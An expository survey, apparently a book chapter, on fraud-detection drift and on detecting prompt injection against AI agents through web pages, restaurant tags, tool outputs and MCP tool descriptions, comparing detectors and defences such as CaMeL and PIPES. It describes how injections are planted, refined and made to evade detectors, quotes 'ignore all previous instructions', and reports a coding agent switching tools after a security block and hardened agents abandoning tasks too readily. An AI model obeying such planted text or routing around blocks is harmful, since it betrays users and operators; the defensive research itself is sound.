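Without labels, a bank can detect only changes in the mix of payments, P(X), as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out. Some harmless changes are therefore far easier to detect than attacks.

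The lockdowns of 2020 sharply changed the mix of card payments. Kraenzlin, Meyer and Nellen (2020), in *COVID-19 and regional shifts in Swiss retail payments*, analysed 1.3 billion card transactions for the Swiss National Bank. At the lowest point, card payments to retailers were about 20% below the previous year's level, and payments to other businesses were about 80% below. By the end of May, retail payments were about 40% above the previous year's level. In Spain, Carvalho, Garcia and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking the COVID-19 crisis with high-resolution transaction data*, found that annual spending growth fell by about 60 percentage points on the day the lockdown began.

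*The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports a Bank of England survey in which about 35% of banks said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse. The survey covered all uses of machine learning, not only fraud detection. *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (2023) tested detectors on online card payments in two countries and found that most did markedly worse on data from 2020 than on data from 2018. That comparison does not separate the effect of lockdowns from the effect of two years of changes in fraud.

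A thief who copies ordinary spending, by contrast, hardly changes the mix of payments but makes a larger share of the ordinary-looking ones fraudulent, so P(y | X) changes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that fraudsters exploit the period before labels arrive by changing their methods while keeping the statistical profile of genuine payments. A monitor that tracks only the mix of payments would miss this fraud, even though it would raise an alarm about the lockdown.

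The bank's decisions have little effect on how honest customers' habits change, while fraudsters alter an attack until it works, according to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021). Banks keep their blocking rules confidential, so outsiders can rarely watch fraudsters adapt to a new one. Email spam is better documented in public. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how simple statistical filters worked well until spammers began to add innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation, and how spammers found new tricks when the filters caught up.

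A bank can use this dependence to look for the cause. Suppose it starts refusing payments above $500 to unfamiliar shops, but only on a randomly chosen half of its cards. A lockdown would affect both halves alike. If confirmed frauds between $400 and $500 double on the cards with the rule and stay level on the others, thieves are probably reacting to the rule, as in the coin-toss test of the suspicious login. The bank still has to wait for the labels, because it must count confirmed frauds. Counting all payments could mislead it, since honest customers may also split a purchase that it has refused.

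### The offender's best disguise

Dalvi and colleagues treat fraud and spam as a game between a classifier and an offender. The offender can change a case x into x′ at a cost W(x, x′) and looks for the lowest-cost change that gets the case past the classifier. The offender makes that change if its cost is less than the gain from getting through.

The defender works out these disguises in advance and recalculates how probable each kind of case is among frauds:

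P′(x′ | fraud) = sum of P(x | fraud) over every x that the offender would turn into x′

Suppose a bank checks whether the connection for an online payment comes from abroad and whether the goods are going to a new address. Of 10,000 payments, 100 are fraudulent. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank 1 unit, and missing a fraudulent one costs it 20.

| Connection and address | Honest payments | Frauds without disguise | Frauds with disguise |
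|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad, new | 99 | 72 | 0 |
| Home country, new | 891 | 18 | 90 |
| Abroad, usual | 891 | 8 | 8 |
| Home country, usual | 8,019 | 2 | 2 |

When frauds are undisguised, the bank should refuse only the first group, because letting it through would cost 72 × 20 = 1,440 and refusing it would cost 99. In every other group, refusing would cost more than the frauds.

A thief can route the connection through the customer's country for $5 and gain $200 worth of goods. But the thief wouldn't receive goods sent to the customer's usual address. The 72 frauds in the first group therefore move to the second. A bank that anticipates this refuses the second group and accepts the first, which now contains only honest payments.

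| Payments the bank refuses | Cost without disguise | Cost with disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad and new address | 659 | 2,099 |
| Home country and new address | 2,531 | 1,091 |
| Any new address | 1,190 | 1,190 |

Anticipating the disguise nearly halves the bank's costs if thieves use it. But if they notice and return to connecting from abroad, the bank does worse than if it had not anticipated the disguise. Refusing every new address costs the bank slightly more than the best reply to the disguise, but thieves gain nothing by switching. The bank can choose this rule because it knows which feature thieves can easily change.

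Dalvi and colleagues tested their method on messages to a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam and 2,412 legitimate. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while their filter, which accounted for the additions, missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could instead swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and their filter missed 164.

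These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the original filter exactly. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) call such perfect knowledge unrealistic, but they also show that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about some simple classifiers to evade them. Secrecy therefore gives those classifiers limited protection.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammers and the filter keep responding to each other, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. When the words that spammers had added no longer counted as evidence of legitimate mail, the spammers dropped them. The words then began to count as evidence again, and the spammers went back to them. Ordinary methods for concept drift allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier, so they do not model this cycle.

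### Keeping some features out of sight

A defender can arrange for an attacker's disguise to be incomplete without predicting what it will be. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) starts from the fact that an attacker who probes a classifier can learn only about features that affect its answers.

In their simplest example, honest cases have the value 1 on two features and malicious cases have 0 on both. If the classifier uses both features, an attacker who tries enough combinations learns to submit (1, 1), which is identical to an honest case. If the classifier uses only the first feature, it accepts (1, 0) as readily as (1, 1), so the attacker cannot learn from its answers that the second feature also distinguishes honest cases from malicious ones.

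Their method works as follows:

1. The defender ranks the features by how well each separates honest from malicious cases, then deals them alternately into two sets, so that both sets are informative.
2. The defender trains one model on each set. The exposed model makes all the decisions, and the hidden model never affects an answer that an outsider can see.
3. For each new case, the system records d = 1 if the models disagree and d = 0 if they agree. It keeps a running average, Dₜ = λDₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)dₜ, where λ is slightly below 1.
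4. If D moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level, the system asks people to label a batch of cases.
5. If the exposed model's accuracy on that batch has fallen significantly, the system retrains both models.

An attacker who has learned to satisfy the exposed model will usually satisfy the hidden one only in part, so disagreement rises.

Sethi and Kantardzic simulated attacks on four datasets: artificial data, mouse movements of people and bots, phishing pages, and handwritten digits. In each stream of 20,000 cases, the attacker began probing after 1,000 cases and attacking after 10,000. The attacker discarded any disguise that seemed uncertain to work. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

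| Method | Accuracy | Cases labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 72.3% | 0% |
| Older detector that counts uncertain cases | 72.1% | 0% |
| Hidden model, same features kept hidden | 91.2% | 3.5% |
| Hidden model, features dealt again after an attack | 93.6% | 2.5% |
| Check every label immediately | 95.7% | 100% |

The older detector missed every attack because the attacker avoided the cases it monitors. The hidden model detected them all and came close to the accuracy achieved with full labelling.

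Disagreement between the models also helps the defender find attacks when they are rare. In a test on the artificial data where 5% of cases were malicious, the defender could label only 25 of the 500 cases collected after an alarm. About 4% of the labeled cases were malicious when the defender chose them at random, compared with 48% when it took up to half of them from cases where the models disagreed. But malicious cases were still 25 times as common in this test as fraud is in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' card data.

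This method depends on outsiders not knowing which hidden features matter. A thief who obtained a bank's records of honest payments could copy every feature, and the models would then have no reason to disagree. Splitting the features again after an attack improves accuracy, but it moves some hidden features into the exposed model, where a patient attacker can learn them. Sethi and Kantardzic advise keeping the original split for as long as it works. Splitting the features can also weaken the exposed model. On the phishing data, a model with all the features was 96.3% accurate, while the weaker of the two split models was 92.1% accurate.

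The tests provide little evidence about how to tell attacks from harmless change, because the honest cases never changed. In a lockdown, one model might rate a customer who starts buying groceries online as normal while the other rates the same customer as unusual, so disagreement would rise without any attack. The labels from step 4 could then help identify the cause. If most of the disputed cases turn out to be fraudulent, thieves have probably changed their methods, and if most are honest, customers have changed their behavior.

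### Asking the customer

The bank could get labels within minutes by asking the customer to confirm a suspicious payment, for instance with a code sent to their phone. This check is a middle option between accepting the payment and refusing it. It takes an honest customer a few seconds, and the result is evidence of who is making the payment.

Suppose the bank flags 1,000 payments a day, of which 50 are fraudulent. Honest customers pass the check 95% of the time and thieves pass it 10% of the time. Refusing an honest customer again does 1 unit of harm, missing a fraud does 20, and inconveniencing an honest customer with a check does 0.05.

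| Response to flagged payments | Honest payments refused | Frauds let through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 0 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Refuse all | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Check identity | about 48 | 5 | 195 |

A failed check has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18 and raises the probability of fraud from 5% to 49%. That is too low to justify closing an account but high enough to justify a call from an investigator. A pass lowers the probability to about 0.6%.

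The checks can also reveal the cause of a wider change. On a normal day, about 91% of flagged payments pass. Suppose the number of flagged payments suddenly triples. The pass rate rises to about 94% if the extra payments all come from honest customers with new habits, but falls to 37% if they all come from thieves. The bank can see the difference the same day, instead of waiting a month for disputes.

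This check works only while thieves fail it more often than customers do. A thief who has taken over the customer's phone number will pass, and if most thieves could do that, passing would be weak evidence that the person is the customer.

The bank should also check a small random sample of the payments it did not flag. Otherwise, it learns only about the kinds of fraud it already suspects. An automatic check would not take up investigators' time. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say that investigators have limited time and would ignore requests to examine payments that are probably genuine.

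The customer's next purchases provide evidence without any check. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a first payment in a foreign country, which looks suspicious until all the following payments come from the same area. More than 90% of the compromised cards they studied had another transaction within a day of the first fraud. On a dataset of over 30 million transactions, a model that used both earlier and later payments detected fraud better than a similar model that used only earlier ones. But waiting gives a thief time to spend more, so it is better suited to deciding whether to block a card than whether to accept a large payment.

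### Customers who send an agent

AI agents that browse and shop for real customers add a new kind of harmless change. The customer is the same, but the device, speed and pattern of clicks may all differ.

Security software already has this problem. *When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, examines a week of records from June 2026 in which coding agents on Windows computers set off rules written for human intruders. By number of computers affected, 56% of the blocked actions involved access to passwords and other credentials. In one case, an agent decrypted data stored by a browser, which is also how an intruder steals passwords. Sophos considers it almost certain that the agent was only automating a browser session.

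In another case, an agent was trying to download Python from its official website. When a rule blocked the Windows tool it was using, the agent tried variations of the command and then a second tool that intruders also favour. Sophos notes that switching methods after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely. Switching is therefore weaker evidence of a live attacker, and any reactivity test that relies on it is less useful.

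Sophos does not recommend exempting agents from the rules. Some of the actions are risky whoever performs them. In one case, an agent tried to make a script run whenever the computer started, and Sophos could not confirm why. The company also calls its data a first look at a short period. The data does not cover payments, so it cannot show how often banks mistake shopping agents for thieves.

The same confusion could easily arise at a checkout, because a shopping agent and a thief's software may both connect from a data centre, fill in forms within a second and try another payment method after a refusal.

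Agents could also make the identity check less informative. If agents made 30% of the honest payments in the earlier example and could not complete the check, honest payments would fail it 33.5% of the time instead of 5%, and the likelihood ratio of a failure would drop from 18 to 2.7. The bank can avoid this by sending the request, with the shop's name and the amount, straight to the customer. It should not rely on the agent to pass the request on, because the web agents in Liu and colleagues' tests rarely consulted their users.

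A bank could also give each agent its own card number with a low spending limit. It could then compare the agent's payments with that agent's history, and the agent's purchases would not distort the customer's usual pattern. If someone used the number from an unknown system, theft would be a much more likely explanation. But the separate number would not help the bank detect that a malicious web page had tricked the agent into buying something, because the payment would still come from the right agent with the right card.

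## Judging whether text read by a language-model agent is an attack

A malicious page can redirect a shopping agent because the language model receives the operator's rules, the user's request, the tool descriptions and everything the tools return as one stream of text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, notes that an agent cannot tell instructions from data by position alone, since text from a tool can redirect it as easily as text from the user.

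Web developers had a similar problem when visitors could type database commands into ordinary forms. One remedy was to remove or encode the characters that a database treats as part of a command. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *PISanitizer* that ordinary language has no such boundary between instructions and data, so a defence has to analyse the text's meaning.

Tools can also remove clues that a person would have. On a screen, an advertisement usually looks different from the article beside it. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) describes how a browser tool may flatten the article, the advertisements and the readers' comments into one sequence. The agent then has to guess who wrote each part.

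### Instructions in harmless text

Harmless text is full of instructions, often the same ones an attacker would use. The simplest test for an attack, looking for instructions in text that should contain only data, can therefore flag harmless text by mistake.

| Text | Harmless source | Hostile source |
|---|---|---|
| "Confirm your password to continue" | The shop, before it takes a payment | A thief's copy of the shop |
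| "Pay by bank transfer to this account" | A bill from the user's landlord | A forged bill with the thief's account number |
| "Install this package first" | A software library's documentation | A page that imitates the documentation |

Even a phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions" is weaker evidence of an attack than it seems, because Khodayari and colleagues also found such phrases in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

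In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well current models separate the two kinds of instruction. They built 38,675 pairs of web pages, mostly around injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real sites. The two pages in a pair have the same content, including buttons, menus and help text, except that one also contains the injection. A detector therefore cannot do well just by learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer.

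When the models read the pages as HTML, GPT-6 Astra flagged 14% of the harmless ones and, judging by its accuracy, missed between 3% and 4% of the injections. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% of the harmless pages but missed about a fifth of the injections. GPT-6 Astra was about 6.7 times as likely to flag a page with an injection as a harmless one (a likelihood ratio of 0.965/0.143). If one page in 1,000 contained an attack, a flag from GPT-6 Astra would raise the probability that a page contained one from 0.1% to about 0.7%.

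Chen and colleagues also trained a small detector on 29,500 of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, it flagged 1.4% of the harmless pages and missed about 2% of the injections. A detector can therefore learn to tell the two kinds of page apart, at least when the new injections come from the same collection as the ones it was trained on.

One such difference is language. In 24% of the pairs, the injection and the page shared no language, usually because someone had put English text on a page in another language. A harmless instruction would rarely be in a different language from the page, so the mismatch is better evidence of an attack than the instruction itself. An attacker can remove the mismatch by translating the injection.

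Attackers can also automate the improvement of injections. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that revises failed injections based on how the agent responded. Some injections that had worked on only a few percent of tasks reached success rates of up to 95% after revision. In the same experiments, some models flagged an injection when asked to look for one but followed the same injection while carrying out a task.

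Test sets can have the opposite flaw, with harmless instructions labeled as attacks. *BIPIA*, a widely used benchmark, hides instructions in emails, tables and code. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that many of these instructions only ask the model to do things like recommend a book or translate its reply, and that detectors gave the texts containing them about the same scores as clean texts. Whether an instruction to translate is out of place depends on what the user asked for.

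### Conflict with the task

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, compare each text with the agent's task. They sort texts into three classes:

- A **misaligned** instruction tries to override the task.
- An **aligned** instruction is consistent with the task.
- A **non-instruction** input neither reinforces nor contradicts the task.

In one example, a user asks for discount coupons for Nike shoes on Amazon. A list of coupons is a non-instruction input, but the same list with advice to try the coupons at checkout is aligned. A reply that proposes a resale scam is misaligned.

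AlignSentinel uses the model's attention scores, which measure how much the model draws on one token (a word or part of a word) when it processes another. The model computes these scores separately in each of several "heads" in every layer. For token i of the tool's output and token j of the user's request, AlignSentinel collects the scores from all H heads in all L layers into one list, zᵢⱼ. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, each list has 1,024 scores. If the output has 100 tokens and the request has 20, there are 2,000 lists.

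The simpler version averages them:

z̄ = (sum of zᵢⱼ over all i and j) / (number of pairs)

A small neural network then turns z̄ into a probability for each class. This works because the model's attention to the user's request drops when it reads a misaligned instruction. But averaging can dilute a few unusual pairs among thousands of ordinary ones, so the better version passes each list through a small network and then averages the outputs.

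Jia and colleagues tested it on tool outputs generated with GPT-4o for 80 imaginary agents, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The better version flagged about 1% of the harmless outputs and missed 2% to 3% of the misaligned instructions. Most of its other errors were harmless confusions between aligned instructions and plain information. On the same kind of data, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms but missed at least 70% of the attacks in every field, from coding to shopping.

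That comparison favors AlignSentinel because Prompt Guard 2 had not been trained on these examples. An ordinary text classifier trained on them missed no attacks in five of the eight fields and up to 17% in the others. AlignSentinel performed fairly well on an outside benchmark, where the better version flagged up to 6% of harmless inputs and missed up to 5% of attacks.

When Jia and colleagues optimised injections to evade the detector, it missed 5% to 8% of them instead of none. But the reworded injections were also worse at controlling the model. Their success rate without any defence fell from 41–49% to 17–20%.

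AlignSentinel checks whether text conflicts with the task, which is different from judging the writer's intent. In one of its test cases, an operator forbids code with infinite loops. A user who asks for code that may contain them counts as misaligned, even if the user is a teacher who wants to show students what goes wrong. AlignSentinel's definition would also miss the thief's login page. The page's request for a password counts as aligned, because the user wants to buy coffee and signing in is a normal step in doing so.

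*PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) uses a similar idea without looking inside the model. A language model reduces the assigned task and each task it finds in the incoming text to summaries of two to five words, such as "manage email" and "send API token". The method reports an injection if any task in the text is unrelated or opposed to the assigned one. With GPT-5-mini, it flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs and missed 3.4% of attacks on *AgentDojo*, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Short summaries can hide important differences, however. Wang and colleagues found that the model sometimes treated "send an email" and "write an email" as the same task, although only sending can leak information.

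### False alarms on tool outputs

Agents read tool output as well as web pages. Most tools return short records, such as a list of calendar events or a payment confirmation. In October 2026, Liu tested how fifteen detectors handle this kind of text.

Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task in AgentDojo with no attacker and no language model, so the outputs were certain to be harmless. This produced 339 outputs from 97 tasks. Liu did the same with *τ-bench*, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and got another 1,533.

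The detectors' false alarm rates ranged from 0% to over 90%. In one banking task, the user wanted to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returned "Password updated.", and a detector called PIGuard gave this message the highest possible injection score.

Performance on ordinary text did not predict these errors. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs. A single flag can stop a task, so these flags stopped 69.1% of the tasks. The average task had 3.5 outputs, and if each had an independent 30.1% chance of being flagged, about 71% of tasks would have at least one flag. Under the same assumption, a detector with a false alarm rate of only 1% would stop 39% of tasks with 50 outputs.

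The format of the text caused some of the false alarms. Each value in the outputs has a field name, such as "message". When Liu removed these names, PIGuard's false alarm rate on one set of outputs fell from 20% to 7%. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of the text. Its false alarm rate on τ-bench was 86% when the label was "other" and 4% when it was "tool result".

Liu also set each detector's threshold to give false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs, then measured how many attacks it caught. The table shows the results for four of the detectors.

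| Detector | Caught on BIPIA | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95% | 2% | 53% |
| Prismor | 4% | 72% | 15% |
| Sheltron | 57% | 20% | 95% |
| Horizon-Labs | 38% | 82% | 100% |

At these settings, an alarm from PIGuard has a likelihood ratio of about 95 on BIPIA but only 2 on AgentDojo. An agent that took the BIPIA figure from a published test and applied it to its own tool outputs would greatly overestimate the probability of an attack.

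Training explains much of the difference. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA. It also included most of the attack sentences that Liu later inserted into τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52% of the attacks whose wording was in its training data and 56% of the others, so familiar wording did not help in an unfamiliar setting. Horizon-Labs was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, and it did best on both agent benchmarks even though its training data included none of their attacks.

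Almost every detector missed most injections that ask for a harmless but unrelated task. PIGuard caught 93% of these on BIPIA, the next best detector caught 39%, and none of the others caught more than 20%. Liu also tried two general-purpose language models that could see the user's request. They caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best specialised detectors caught.

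These detection rates are optimistic because the attacks came from fixed templates and Liu set each threshold on the same harmless examples used to measure false alarms. The false alarm rates at the detectors' normal settings do not depend on an attacker, but they could differ on real tool outputs, which are messier than simulated ones.

### A payment request that text cannot settle

PISanitizer, a defence by Geng and colleagues, removes instructions from the data whoever wrote them, without trying to decide whether they are hostile. A separate language model first receives the data and is told to follow any instructions in it. The method lets this model produce a single token, finds the stretch of text that received the most attention, and deletes it if the attention was above a threshold. The main model then reads what is left. An attacker faces a dilemma, because an instruction that is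 harder for a model to ignore is also easier for PISanitizer to find.

On AgentDojo, PISanitizer reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 48% to 3%. But when there was no attack, the agent completed 71% of its tasks, compared with 82% without the defence. Geng and colleagues examined 13 cases in which PISanitizer had caused a problem and found that in 11 it had deleted an instruction the agent needed.

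One of these was a request to pay a bill by bank transfer to a particular account number. The user had asked the agent to pay the bill, so the instruction was aligned with the task. A thief could replace the account number and change nothing else. The text would then be equally likely whether it was genuine or an attack (a likelihood ratio of one), so a better language model could not tell which it was by reading the sentence more carefully.

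Evidence from outside the sentence could show whether it is an attack. The agent could compare the number with the one on last month's bill, look up the account holder's name, or check who sent the file. Geng and colleagues suggest asking a person to confirm sensitive actions such as payments.

PISanitizer also fails when the attacker's text contains no instruction. For example, if a user asks which software package is best for reading web pages, the agent may recommend a malicious one because an attacker planted a statement that it is the best.

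### Who may say what

PIPES is meant for attacks in which a false statement leads the agent to choose the wrong action by itself. Kariyappa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants mild rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The delivery platform lists Honest Bowl with a rating of 4.5 and Attacker Noodles with 3.9. Each restaurant can write its own tags, which are normally descriptions such as "spicy" or "vegetarian".

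If Attacker Noodles uses its tags to tell the agent to ignore other restaurants, a guardrail that reviews the agent's actions can detect that the instruction came from the tags rather than the user, and block the purchase. But if the restaurant instead writes in its tags that its rating is now 4.9, the agent accepts the claim and chooses Attacker Noodles. The guardrail approves the purchase because the user asked for the highest-rated restaurant.

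PIPES checks the tool's output before it reaches the agent and applies two tests to each part:

1. **Is this the kind of content that this part should contain?** Tags should describe the food, so a rating does not belong there.
2. **Does it contradict a more trusted source?** The platform's own rating field says 3.9, and the platform ranks above the restaurant.

A language model runs both tests, and the system removes any part that fails either. The agent then sees the listing without the tag and orders from Honest Bowl.

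For structured data such as restaurant listings, the system needs a description of what each field should contain and who controls it. PIPES treats fields with a fixed format, such as numbers, as trusted and uses them to check the others. Emails and web pages could contain almost anything, so what to expect from them depends on what the agent was doing. If it opened the inbox to find a login code from GitHub, it should expect a code sent by GitHub. An email from another sender with a different code meets neither expectation.

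Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES on 195 attack cases in six groups of tasks. After each failed attempt, the attacker saw the reasoning of both the agent and the defence, and could rewrite the planted text up to nine times. The table gives averages over the six groups for agents that used Gemma 4 31B.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Score on tasks without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 90.6% |
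| Guardrail that reviews actions | 21.0% | 82.5% |
| PromptArmor, which removes suspected injections | 33.7% | 91.2% |
| DRIFT, which removes injections and checks actions against a plan | 11.4% | 83.1% |
| PIPES | 2.3% | 92.5% |

With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, attacks succeeded 21.6% of the time without a defence and 1.1% with PIPES. The task score rose slightly with PIPES, but this is probably noise, since three of the groups had only 20 tasks each. More importantly, PIPES did not visibly lower the score, while two of the other defences lowered it by about 8 points.

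Like AlignSentinel, PIPES does not determine intent. An honest restaurant that put "rated 4.9 by our customers" in its tags would lose that tag even if the claim were true. This mistake does little harm because the agent still has the platform's rating, but removing the only copy of something the agent needed would do more harm.

PIPES depends on knowing who controls each part of a tool's output. If the system wrongly recorded that the platform wrote the tags, it would no longer treat a false rating in them as coming from a less trusted source. It could then catch the rating only by checking it against what tags should contain. Tool developers rarely publish who controls each part, so Kariyappa and colleagues had to compile this information from documentation and sample outputs. They did not test an attacker who had compromised a trusted source or who controlled several parts at once.

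A false statement can also pass both tests. If a restaurant bought fake reviews until the platform itself listed it at 4.9, the rating would be in the right field and come from the right source. Similarly, in the bank transfer example, PIPES could reject a payment request in a product review, but a thief who had taken over the landlord's email account could send a new account number from the expected address.

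### Changes to the tools themselves

An agent's tools can change too. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a server offer tools to any compatible agent. Each tool comes with a description in ordinary language, which the model reads to decide when and how to use the tool. An attacker who controls the description can plant instructions in it, and these can affect the agent even if it never uses the tool.

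The server can rewrite a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. According to *ChainWatch* (2026), the agent's software has no built-in way to detect this. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) attributes the problem to the lack of fixed versions, which lets a server pass an inspection and behave differently later. *MCPGuard* (2025) adds that the protocol provides no way to verify where a description came from.

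A check for rewrites is easy to add. The agent's software can save the approved description and compare it with the current one before each use. It should always compare against the approved version, not the most recent one, because *MCP-38* (2026) warns of attackers who make many small changes that each look harmless. A baseline updated after each change would miss them, as the adaptive control chart missed the slow saboteur.

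But developers also rewrite descriptions to fix errors and add features, so the comparison shows only that something has changed. In *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, Song, Dai and Tao (2026) look for the cause by checking the description against the tool's code. A language model summarises what the code does. It then compares the summary with the description and reports a mismatch if the description contains any action or requirement that the code does not support.

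In one example, a tool returns the name of the current folder. Its poisoned description also includes an instruction for the agent to write that name to a file before doing anything else. The tool's code doesn't write to a file, so the method reports a mismatch.

Song and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on 377 tools with poisoned descriptions and 126 harmless ones. With the model Qwen3-14B, the check was right 93.8% of the time. It missed 3.5% of the poisoned tools and flagged 12.7% of the harmless ones. Accuracy alone overstates how well the check worked, because a method that flagged every tool would have been right 75% of the time. A smaller model that read only the descriptions missed no attacks but flagged 91.3% of the harmless tools.

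A mismatch is 7.6 times as likely for a hostile description as for a benign one (0.965/0.127). If 1 in 100 rewritten descriptions were hostile, a mismatch would raise the probability of an attack to about 7%, and a match would lower it to 0.04%. Nearly all the false alarms that Song and colleagues examined came from descriptions that overstated what the code did, a common fault in honest software. In two of the missed cases, the planted instructions disrupted the model doing the checking, so it gave no usable answer.

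They tested one version of each tool and left automatic rechecking after an update for future work. The table shows what the check should report for different changes to a price-lookup tool.

| Change to the tool | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The code and the description both gain a choice of currency | Match |
| The description gains an order to read the user's saved passwords first, and the code stays the same | Mismatch |
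| The description announces a feature that the developer has not finished | Mismatch, although harmless |
| The code starts to send the user's searches to an advertiser, and the description says so | Match, although the user may object |

The check tests whether a tool's description matches its code, which explains the last row. A harmful tool therefore passes if the harm is openly described. Song and colleagues also assumed that the code itself was harmless. An attacker who can edit the code could add misleading comments that cause the checker to make errors.

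The check is not possible for many remote tools, because the server gives the agent a description of the tool but not its code. *MCP-38* describes attackers who keep a tool's description unchanged but replace its code or redirect requests to a different server. The description would still match the saved copy, so the agent would have to notice the attack from what the tool returns, or rely on limits on what the tool can access.

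## What a language-model agent should do when it suspects an attack

An agent that cannot inspect a tool's code can still refuse to follow instructions in the tool's output. If it never follows instructions in outside text, it does not have to work out whether an attacker or a careless business wrote a suspicious one. It could instead base its response on how likely an attack is, which lets it follow useful instructions but relies on its judgment.

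### Text without authority

The CaMeL framework (Debenedetti et al., 2025) splits the agent into parts so that outside text has no authority over it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how the parts work together. Suppose a user asks the agent to email last month's coffee receipt to an accountant.

1. A language model that sees the user's request, but no outside text, writes a plan in the form of a short program: find the receipt, look up the accountant's address, send the email.
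2. A second language model reads the outside text and returns only what the plan needs, such as the name of the receipt file. It cannot use any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It records the provenance of each value, meaning where the value came from.
4. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the values and their provenance against security rules. One rule might allow receipts to go only to addresses in the user's contacts.

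Suppose an attacker has hidden an instruction in an email to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The planning model never reads the instruction. The reading model may try to follow it but cannot send anything. It could return the attacker's address as the accountant's, but the interpreter would block the email because the address did not come from the contacts.

CaMeL works with any language model because it adds rules around the model without changing it. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, some features of which make it hard to prove in advance where the data will go.

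Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared defences for agents that ran GPT-4o on the AgentDojo tasks.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Sanitizer (a model that deletes suspicious text) | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
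| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but its task completion rate without an attack was about 29 percentage points lower. Differences in set-up may explain some of that gap, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues copied CaMeL's figures from published results. The sanitizer also stopped every attack, but they consider the benchmark's attacks weak, and a cleverer injection might get past a model that judges text. CaMeL's interpreter limits what is permitted, so its protection depends less on how persuasive the injection is.

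Whether CaMeL is worth using depends on how often tasks contain attacks. Suppose a completed task is worth 1 and a successful attack is worth −100. By the figures in the table, CaMeL does better than no defence once more than about 1 task in 200 contains an attack.

A fixed plan does not suit tasks in which the right steps depend on text that the planning model is not allowed to read. For example, a user may ask an agent to work through a to-do list, follow a software library's installation guide or do what a colleague requested in an email. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) excludes such tasks from its definition of prompt injection, along with cases in which the agent has to decide for itself whether to trust a source.

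The user can limit which actions the agent may take when it follows instructions in a text. With a shopping list, for example, the agent might be allowed to put the listed goods in the basket but not to pay or send messages. An attacker who planted an item on the list could then make the agent add the wrong coffee, but the user would see it before paying. Installation guides are harder to limit in this way, because following one means running code, and code can do almost anything. The agent can run that code on an isolated machine that holds no passwords.

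### Matching the response to the suspicion

An agent that weighs how likely an attack is can follow more of the instructions its user would have wanted it to follow. When an instruction is unexpected, the agent can follow it, ask the user, ignore it and continue, or stop. The losses in the table are invented, and a completed task is again worth 1.

| Response | Cost if the text is innocent | Cost if it is an attack | Cheapest when the probability of an attack is |
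|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the instruction | 0 | 100 | Below 0.1% |
| Ask the user | 0.1 (the interruption) | 5.1 (the user wrongly approves 5% of attacks) | 0.1% to 3% |
| Ignore the text and continue | 0.2 (one task in five needed it) | 2 (the text still sways the agent 2% of the time) | 3% to 44% |
| Stop | 1 (the lost task) | 1 (the lost task) | Above 44% |

With these values, the agent should ask the user about a web page if a detector's flag raises the probability of an attack to 0.7%, as in the earlier GPT-6 Astra example. It should ignore a rewritten tool description that has a 7% chance of being hostile. Asking works only if users read the question. If they approved half of all attacks out of habit, asking would almost never be the best response.

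An agent that stops too readily is easy for an attacker to block. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the usual ways of hardening an agent can teach it to give up as soon as something in its data seems wrong. The attack then fails, but the user's task is left unfinished too.

The agent can report what it found whichever response it chooses. A report about a harmless page takes up a few minutes of someone's time and may still get a broken page repaired. The report should go to the user or the operator, never to a contact address listed on the suspicious page.

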